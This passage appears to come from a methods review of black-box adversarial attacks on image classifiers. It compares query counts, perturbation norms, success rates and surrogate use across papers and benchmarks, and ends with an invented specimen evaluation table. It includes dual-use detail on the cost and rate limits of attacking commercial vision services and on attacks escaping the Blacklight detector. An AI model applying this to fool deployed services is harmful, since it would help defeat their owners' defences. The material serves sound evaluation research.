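IMPACT uses slightly fewer queries than STROKE at the smaller budget and clearly more at the larger one. Counting the queries spent on failed attacks explains only part of this. If IMPACT had simply continued its unfinished attacks, at most 5.8% of images could have used up to 5,000 extra queries each, adding no more than 290 to the mean. The published mean rose by 368, so the results must come from different runs or from a search that changes with the budget. Gupta and colleagues took IMPACT's figures from an earlier paper. When they ran the attack themselves with a budget of 10,000 queries, its mean was 839, much closer to STROKE's 796.

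Some attacks behave differently depending on the total query budget. Tariolle and Yger note that Square Attack shrinks its squares on a schedule that depends on the total number of steps. Its success rate after the first 1,000 queries of a 10,000-query run can therefore differ from its success rate in a run planned for 1,000. A curve measured under one budget only approximates what the attacker could achieve with each smaller budget.

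Hard-label attacks that look for the smallest change have a misclassified image almost from the start, so they need a different kind of curve. *BlackboxBench* (2023) plots success against queries for score-based attacks and adversarial distance against queries for hard-label attacks. *CGBA* (2023), which introduces a hard-label attack, also reports the area under its median-distance curve, where a smaller area means faster progress.

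That area can favour an attack with a worse final result. Suppose one attack immediately reaches a distance of 10 and stays there for 1,000 queries, for an area of 10,000. Another stays at 50 for 200 queries and then drops to 2 for the remaining 800, for an area of 11,600. The second attack ends at one-fifth of the first's distance but has the larger area.

### Money, waiting time and computation

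Query counts weight every query equally. On a commercial service, the attacker has to pay for queries and may have to wait. *Transferability of White-box Perturbations* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports typical prices of $0.30 to $1.50 per thousand requests and limits of 120 to 1,800 requests per minute. The table applies these ranges to four query counts.

| Queries | Price | Time at 1,800 per minute | Time at 120 per minute |
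|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $0.06 to $0.30 | 7 seconds | 1.7 minutes |
| 10,000 | $3 to $15 | 6 minutes | 83 minutes |
| 100,000 | $30 to $150 | 56 minutes | 14 hours |
| 1,200,000 | $360 to $1,800 | 11 hours | 7 days |

The query count in the last row is roughly what the original Boundary Attack needed to converge on one ImageNet picture. The count in the first row matches the average that Shen and colleagues report for their hard-label attack, which succeeded about 90% of the time on services from Amazon, Microsoft, Baidu and Tencent. At these prices, cost would hardly deter someone who wants a single adversarial image. Testing 1,000 images with 10,000 queries each would cost a researcher $3,000 to $15,000 and take 58 days under the slowest rate limit.

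Shen and colleagues' attack has a low query count partly because the attacker computes perturbations on surrogate networks and sends only the resulting candidates to the service. SQBA also calculates gradients on a surrogate, and these calculations do not count as queries.

Even without a surrogate, two attacks with similar query counts can need very different amounts of computation. In Gupta and colleagues' own runs on one GPU, STROKE averaged 796 queries and took 0.22 seconds per image. IMPACT averaged 839 queries but took 22.53 seconds, about 100 times as long, because its evolutionary search requires much more computation between queries.

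This difference matters to a researcher testing a local network, but much less to someone attacking a service with a rate limit. At 1,800 requests per minute, STROKE's queries would take about 27 seconds and IMPACT's about 28. Even if IMPACT couldn't do any of its computation while waiting for answers, it would take only about twice as long as STROKE in total. At 120 requests per minute, it would take about 11% longer.

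The risk of detection also varies between attacks. Blacklight, a defence for online services, flags series of suspiciously similar queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* reports that Blacklight detected none of the paper's attacks. If a service blocks accounts that send suspicious queries, an attack that escapes detection may be more practical even if it needs more queries.

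## When can figures from different papers be compared?

Two papers use HopSkipJump, a hard-label attack, as a baseline. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (January 2026), it fooled ResNet-50 on 20.5% of images within 1,000 queries. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that its mean adversarial distance against a vision transformer was 37.8 with 1,000 queries per image. Both tests were untargeted and used ImageNet, but the figures don't show which network resisted better, because one is a share of images and the other is the average size of the change made to an image.

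### Success at a fixed size, or size at a fixed cost

The 2026 paper uses a fixed-budget design, in which the evaluator sets the largest allowed change, here an L-infinity norm of 0.05, and counts the images on which the attack succeeds. Ma and colleagues use a distance-based design, in which the evaluator gives each attack a fixed number of queries and averages the smallest successful changes the attack finds.

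Both designs summarise the same curve. Let S(ε) be the share of images for which an attack has found a successful change of size ε or less after a given number of queries. A fixed-budget test reports one point on this curve, and the mean distance is the area above it:

mean distance = ∫ [1 − S(ε)] dε, from ε = 0 upwards.

The area doesn't determine the height of the curve at any one point. For example, two attacks can have the same mean distance over ten images but different success rates at a given distance.

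| | Distances | Mean | Success at ε = 4 | Success at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 6 on all ten images | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Attack B | 2 on eight images, 22 on two | 6 | 80% | 80% |

The mean distance limits what the success rate can be. If the mean is m, the share of images with a distance of ε or more is at most m/ε. For L2 attacks on ImageNet, Ma and colleagues count a distance below √(0.001d) as a success, where d is the number of pixel values. For ViT this threshold is 12.3. HopSkipJump's mean distance after 10,000 queries was 5.6, so its success rate must have been at least 54%. After 1,000 queries the mean was 37.8, and the success rate could have been anything from 0% to 93%. It could not have been higher because no change to an image of this size can have an L2 distance above √d, which is 388.

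Success rates can be converted into a mean distance only if they were measured at many values of ε. *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of black-box attacks, reports these for score-based attacks at L-infinity budgets from 1/255 to 32/255. Square Attack's success rate rose from 31% to 100% over this range, while NES reached only 79% at the largest budget. Even these curves differ from those of an attack that minimises distance, because the attacker knew the limit in advance. Square Attack always uses the full budget, so the size of its final perturbation isn't a measure of the smallest change that would have worked.

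### Which image the distance refers to

An L2 distance also depends on the size of the image. The table compares square colour pictures.

| Side in pixels | L2 size if every value moves by 8/255 | Typical change per value at an L2 size of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.7 | 23/255 |
| 224 | 12.2 | 3.3/255 |
| 299 | 16.2 | 2.5/255 |
| 1,024 | 55.6 | 0.7/255 |

Ma and colleagues tested two Inception networks on 299-pixel images and the other ImageNet networks on 224-pixel images. They raised the success threshold from 12.3 to 16.4 for the larger images but did not adjust the mean distances for image size. The same mean distance therefore represents a fainter change on Inception-v4 than on ViT.

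Dividing an L2 distance by √d corrects for the number of values, but it doesn't measure how much of the change reaches the network. With nearest-neighbour resizing from 1,024 to 224 pixels, an L2 change of 16.5 spread evenly over the file delivers about as much change to the network as one of 3.6 confined to the pixels that the resizer copies. No fixed factor can convert distances in the file into distances at the network's input, because the conversion depends on where the attacker put the change. To calculate the distance at the input, a reader needs the original and adversarial files and the preprocessor.

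Papers also measure perturbation size differently. BlackboxBench plots the mean squared change per pixel value for hard-label attacks, while Brendel and colleagues reported the median of this measure for the Boundary Attack. Their median of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ on ResNet-50 corresponds to a median L2 distance of about 0.12 on a 224×224 image. The same conversion doesn't work for means. For example, distances of 2 and 10 have a mean of 6, but the square root of their mean square is 7.2.

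A success rate measured under an L-infinity budget also gives a minimum success rate for the same images under a large enough L2 budget. On a 224-pixel colour image, a change with an L-infinity size of 0.05 has an L2 size of at most 0.05 × √(224 × 224 × 3), or about 19.4. HopSkipJump's 20.5% success rate is therefore a minimum for its final images at an L2 budget of 19.4, but it gives no minimum at the threshold of 12.3 that Ma and colleagues use.

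### Three tables side by side

The random noise study by Qin and colleagues, the October 2026 paper on gradient confusion, and GRAPHITE all report a percentage with a query count, but these figures measure different things in each paper.

| | GRAPHITE, 2020 | Qin and colleagues, 2021 | Gradient confusion, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Mean transform-robustness | Attack failure rate | Attack success rate |
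| Queries | Mean over all pairs of signs in the main test | Mean over successful attacks | Mean over successful attacks |
| Size of the change | Share of the image in the mask | Fixed norm budget | Fixed norm budget |
| Usual query budget | 20,000 for the last stage only | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Missing from these columns | Share of attacks above a chosen threshold; accuracy without an attack | Clean accuracy; success when someone resubmits the finished image | Clean accuracy; success after a transformation |

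Only the conversion between failure and success rates needs no further information. Including failed attacks in the mean query count requires the number of queries they used, and calculating robust accuracy requires the clean accuracy on the same images. Calculating a success rate for GRAPHITE requires the scores of the individual attacks.

Two figures in the same units may still describe different tests. Qin and colleagues report a 35.3% failure rate for Square Attack against input noise, which is a success rate of 64.7%. The gradient confusion paper reports an 80.5% success rate for the same attack against the same kind of defence. Both used an L-infinity budget of 0.05, but Qin and colleagues used ImageNet, an Inception v3 network, noise of 0.02 and 10,000 queries, while the later paper used CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18, noise of 0.01 and 1,000 queries. The 16-point gap can't be attributed to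 any one of these differences.

### What the attacker had to work with

Suya and colleagues classified the 164 attacks in their survey by four features of the threat model, meaning what the attacker knows and can do:

- whether the attacker can query the target before submitting the final image
- whether the target returns only a label, scores for a few classes or scores for all of them
- whether the attacker's own data overlap with the target's training data completely, partly or not at all
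- whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model.

They put ready-made surrogate networks in an additional category, because someone who downloads a network benefits from its training data without having the data. They found no attacks designed for someone who has plenty of data from a different source than the target's, although such data are easy to collect online.

The type of output the target returns can affect the success rate more than the choice of attack does. Suya and colleagues put the success rate of the best hard-label attack at 20% within 10,000 queries, while attacks that receive all the scores succeed almost every time.

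ODS-RGF, a score-based attack, takes its search directions from surrogate networks. The paper that introduced it found that it needed fewer queries than Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues also re-examined this ranking, giving Square Attack access to the same four surrogates in the simplest way they could. Their version, Hybrid-Square, first builds adversarial images on the surrogates and submits them to the target, then runs Square Attack only on the images that failed to transfer.

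| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | Yes | 100% | 117 |

With equal access to the surrogates, the baseline, Square Attack, needed an average of 117 queries, less than a tenth as many as the attack that had outperformed it. That average probably reflects the surrogates more than Square Attack itself. If a transferred image needs one query and the remaining images need the usual average of 2,317, about 95% of the images must have transferred.

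The results of Ma and colleagues similarly depend on surrogates. Their attack, Prior-OPT, adds search directions from surrogates to Sign-OPT. On a Swin Transformer, the mean distance after 10,000 queries was 9.9 for Sign-OPT, 9.6 for Prior-OPT with one surrogate, and 2.6 for Prior-OPT with five. Ma and colleagues conclude that Prior-OPT significantly outperforms all its rivals in untargeted attacks, but some of its lead comes from using two surrogates when one rival, SQBA, has only one.

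When Prior-OPT and SQBA use the same single surrogate, the results are mixed. On Inception-v4, Prior-OPT's mean distance after 10,000 queries was 4.0, compared with 7.4 for SQBA. On ViT, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, SQBA was well ahead after 2,000 queries (14.0, compared with 22.7 for Prior-OPT), but both reached 5.2 after 10,000. Starting Prior-OPT from an adversarial image built on the surrogate narrowed the early gap and gave it a small lead at 10,000 queries.

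Suya and colleagues also recommend harder tests. In their untargeted test on Inception v3, Square Attack fooled the network on about 35% of images with its first query, which contains random noise and uses no feedback from the network. A high success rate on such a task may therefore come largely from images on which almost any attack would succeed. Targeted attacks, smaller perturbation budgets and adversarially trained networks show the differences between methods more clearly.

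Comparing attacks at equal computing time instead of equal query counts can also reverse their ranking. Suya and colleagues compared RayS with a hard-label attack that uses Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method for choosing each query carefully. The Bayesian attack had the higher success rate at low query counts, but RayS had a much higher one for the same amount of local computing time. The paper on the Bayesian attack did not compare it with RayS, which had appeared at the same conference a year earlier.

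### What BlackboxBench standardises

BlackboxBench makes comparisons easier by running 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks in the same software. It tests the query attacks on 14 networks, using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class. It includes targeted and untargeted attacks, with both L2 and L-infinity limits on the perturbation. For each query attack, it reports the success rate and the mean and median number of queries for successful attacks.

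Five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet photographs gave similar average results and the same ranking of attacks, although results for individual images varied widely. Papers that each draw their own 1,000 photographs, one per class, can therefore be compared if the rest of the test is the same.

The benchmark's best score-based attack, MCG, and its best hard-label attack, CISA, both use surrogates. The benchmark puts score-based attacks with surrogates in a separate category, but groups CISA with gradient-estimation attacks such as HopSkipJump, which uses no surrogate. Suya and colleagues warn about this kind of unequal comparison. The best random-search methods were Square Attack among score-based attacks and RayS among hard-label attacks.

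Attacks in BlackboxBench may also differ from their published versions. Ma and colleagues point out that RayS supports only untargeted L-infinity attacks, yet BlackboxBench also ranks it among targeted attacks. The benchmark extends most attacks to both norms, even those designed for only one.

BlackboxBench compares how hard networks are to attack by dividing the mean query count over successful attacks by the success rate. This ratio can rank networks in the wrong order. Suppose attacks on network A succeed 90% of the time with a mean of 1,000 queries, and those on network B succeed 50% of the time with a mean of 400. The ratios are 1,111 and 800, so B looks easier to attack. But if each failed attack uses its full query budget of 10,000, the attacker makes about 2,100 queries per success on A and 10,400 on B.

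The query budget affects conclusions about defences too. BlackboxBench finds that random input noise mainly increases the number of queries an attack needs, while adversarial training mainly lowers its success rate. Qin and colleagues found that noise made many more attacks fail within 10,000 queries. Some score-based attacks in BlackboxBench's defence tests used 30,000 to 40,000 queries, so a larger budget may have let some attacks succeed that would have failed within 10,000. The two sets of tests also differed in other ways, including the attacker's goal.

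None of BlackboxBench's three metrics measures survival under transformations. The benchmark includes the random noise defence, but a success rate against it doesn't show how often the finished image would succeed again. The January 2026 hard-label paper tests its attack on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs that already contain blur, noise or other corruptions before the attack begins. The test therefore doesn't show whether an adversarial image would survive being blurred afterwards. Survival figures have to come from separate studies, such as Yuan and Zhang's tests of adversarial patches from many viewpoints.

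### Hard-label papers in 2025 and 2026

Ma and colleagues report mean distances over 1,000 images at several query counts, success rates at a stated threshold, and the area under the distance curve. Readers can therefore compare these results with those of either design if the norm, network and surrogates match.

The January 2026 paper introduces DPAttack and reports success rates at a fixed perturbation size, along with the mean and median number of queries used in successful attacks. It tests 200 images, so each image accounts for half a percentage point. At a success rate of 20%, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points, so chance could easily explain why HopSkipJump's reported success rate drops from 20.0% with 300 queries to 16.5% with 400. DPAttack's lead at 50 queries is too large to be due to chance. It succeeded on 55.0% of images, while the next-best attack, ADBA, succeeded on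 22.5%. At 3,000 queries the rates were 100% and 99.0%, a difference of two images.

The paper tests two versions of DPAttack, which choose the block size of the starting pattern differently. One version chooses it separately for each image, which takes about 15 queries on an ordinary network, and these count towards the budget. The other uses whichever fixed size had the highest average success rate across the query budgets. This version succeeded on 37.0% of images with 10 queries, but that count excludes the queries used to find the best size. If the size was chosen using the same 200 images, the success rate may also be slightly too high.

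In *Contract And Conquer* (March 2026), Chistyakova and Pautov proposed an attack that trains a separate surrogate for each target image. The attacker selects the 299 images closest to the target image from 10,000 others, queries the model with these and the target image, and trains the surrogate on the answers. The attacker then attacks the surrogate and submits the resulting image to the model. If that fails, the attacker adds the failed image and its label to the training set, searches a smaller region and tries again. Chistyakova and Pautov prove that this succeeds within a fixed number of rounds if the surrogate meets certain conditions.

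The published procedure subtracts the first 300 queries, which label the attack's first training set, from the query budget. The attacker selects new pictures for every target image, so attacking more images doesn't reduce the average number of queries per image much unless the sets overlap. DPAttack had already fooled ResNet-50 on 83.5% of images after 300 queries. The procedure then subtracts one query per round, although each round produces ten adversarial images. If the attacker submits all ten, a budget of 1,000 allows 70 more rounds instead of the 700 that the procedure assumes.

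After a success, the attacker can use any remaining queries to look for a smaller change. A fair comparison therefore needs both the number of queries at the first success and the distance from the original input when the budget runs out.

The three attacks also require different resources, so giving each attacker 1,000 queries would not make the comparison equal. DPAttack needs no data or surrogate, Prior-OPT needs pretrained networks, and *Contract And Conquer* needs a set of images and enough computing power to train repeatedly.

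### A specimen table

The table describes an invented test of one score-based attack, with enough detail to recompute its main rates.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Attacker's resources | All scores; no surrogate or other data |
| Target | ImageNet network with no defence; file and model input both 224 × 224 pixels |
| Goal | Any class other than the true one |
| Perturbation budget | L-infinity 8/255, measured on the submitted file |
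| Transformations | Rotation, uniform from −30° to 30°, then JPEG, quality uniform from 60 to 95 |
| Query budget | 10,000 per image, counting every transformed copy |
| Test images | 1,000 |
| Correct without transformation, then attacked | 800 |
| Final test | 100 new draws per image, with the same draws for its clean and attacked versions |
| Correct answers on the 800 clean images | 68,000 of 80,000 |
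| Correct answers on the other 200 clean images | 5,000 of 20,000 |
| Correct answers on the 800 attacked images | 20,400 of 80,000 |
| Threshold for success | At least 80 wrong answers in 100 draws |
| Clean images that meet the threshold | 16 of the 800 |
| Successes according to the search | 520 |
| Successes in the final test | 480 |
| Of these, found within 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 queries | 96, 288 and 480 |
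| Queries on the 480 confirmed successes | 1,440,000 |
| Queries on the 40 images that failed the final test | 160,000 |
| Queries on the 280 images that used the full budget | 2,800,000 |
| Tuning | 12 settings on 50 other images; 3,000,000 queries to the target |

A reader can then calculate the following:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy without transformations | 800 / 1,000 | 80% |
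| Clean accuracy under the transformations | 73,000 / 100,000 | 73% |
| Mean transform-robustness | 59,600 / 80,000 | 74.5% |
| Share of correct answers lost to the attack | 1 − 20,400 / 68,000 | 70% |
| Success rate according to the search | 520 / 800 | 65% |
| Success rate in the final test | 480 / 800 | 60% |
| Success rate with no attack at all | 16 / 800 | 2% |
| Mean queries per confirmed success, successes only | 1,440,000 / 480 | 3,000 |
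| Mean queries per attacked image | 4,400,000 / 800 | 5,500 |
| All queries per confirmed success, with tuning | 7,400,000 / 480 | 15,417 |

Counting every unsuccessful attack as using the full 10,000 queries would give a mean of 5,800 per image, which is too high because 40 of the searches stopped early. The totals leave out the 180,000 queries that the evaluator used for the final test and clean baseline.

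To recompute a success rate with a threshold of 90 wrong answers instead of 80, a reader would need the number of wrong answers for each image. The reader would need the adversarial images, and would have to test them on the target again, to get the rate for a different set of transformations.
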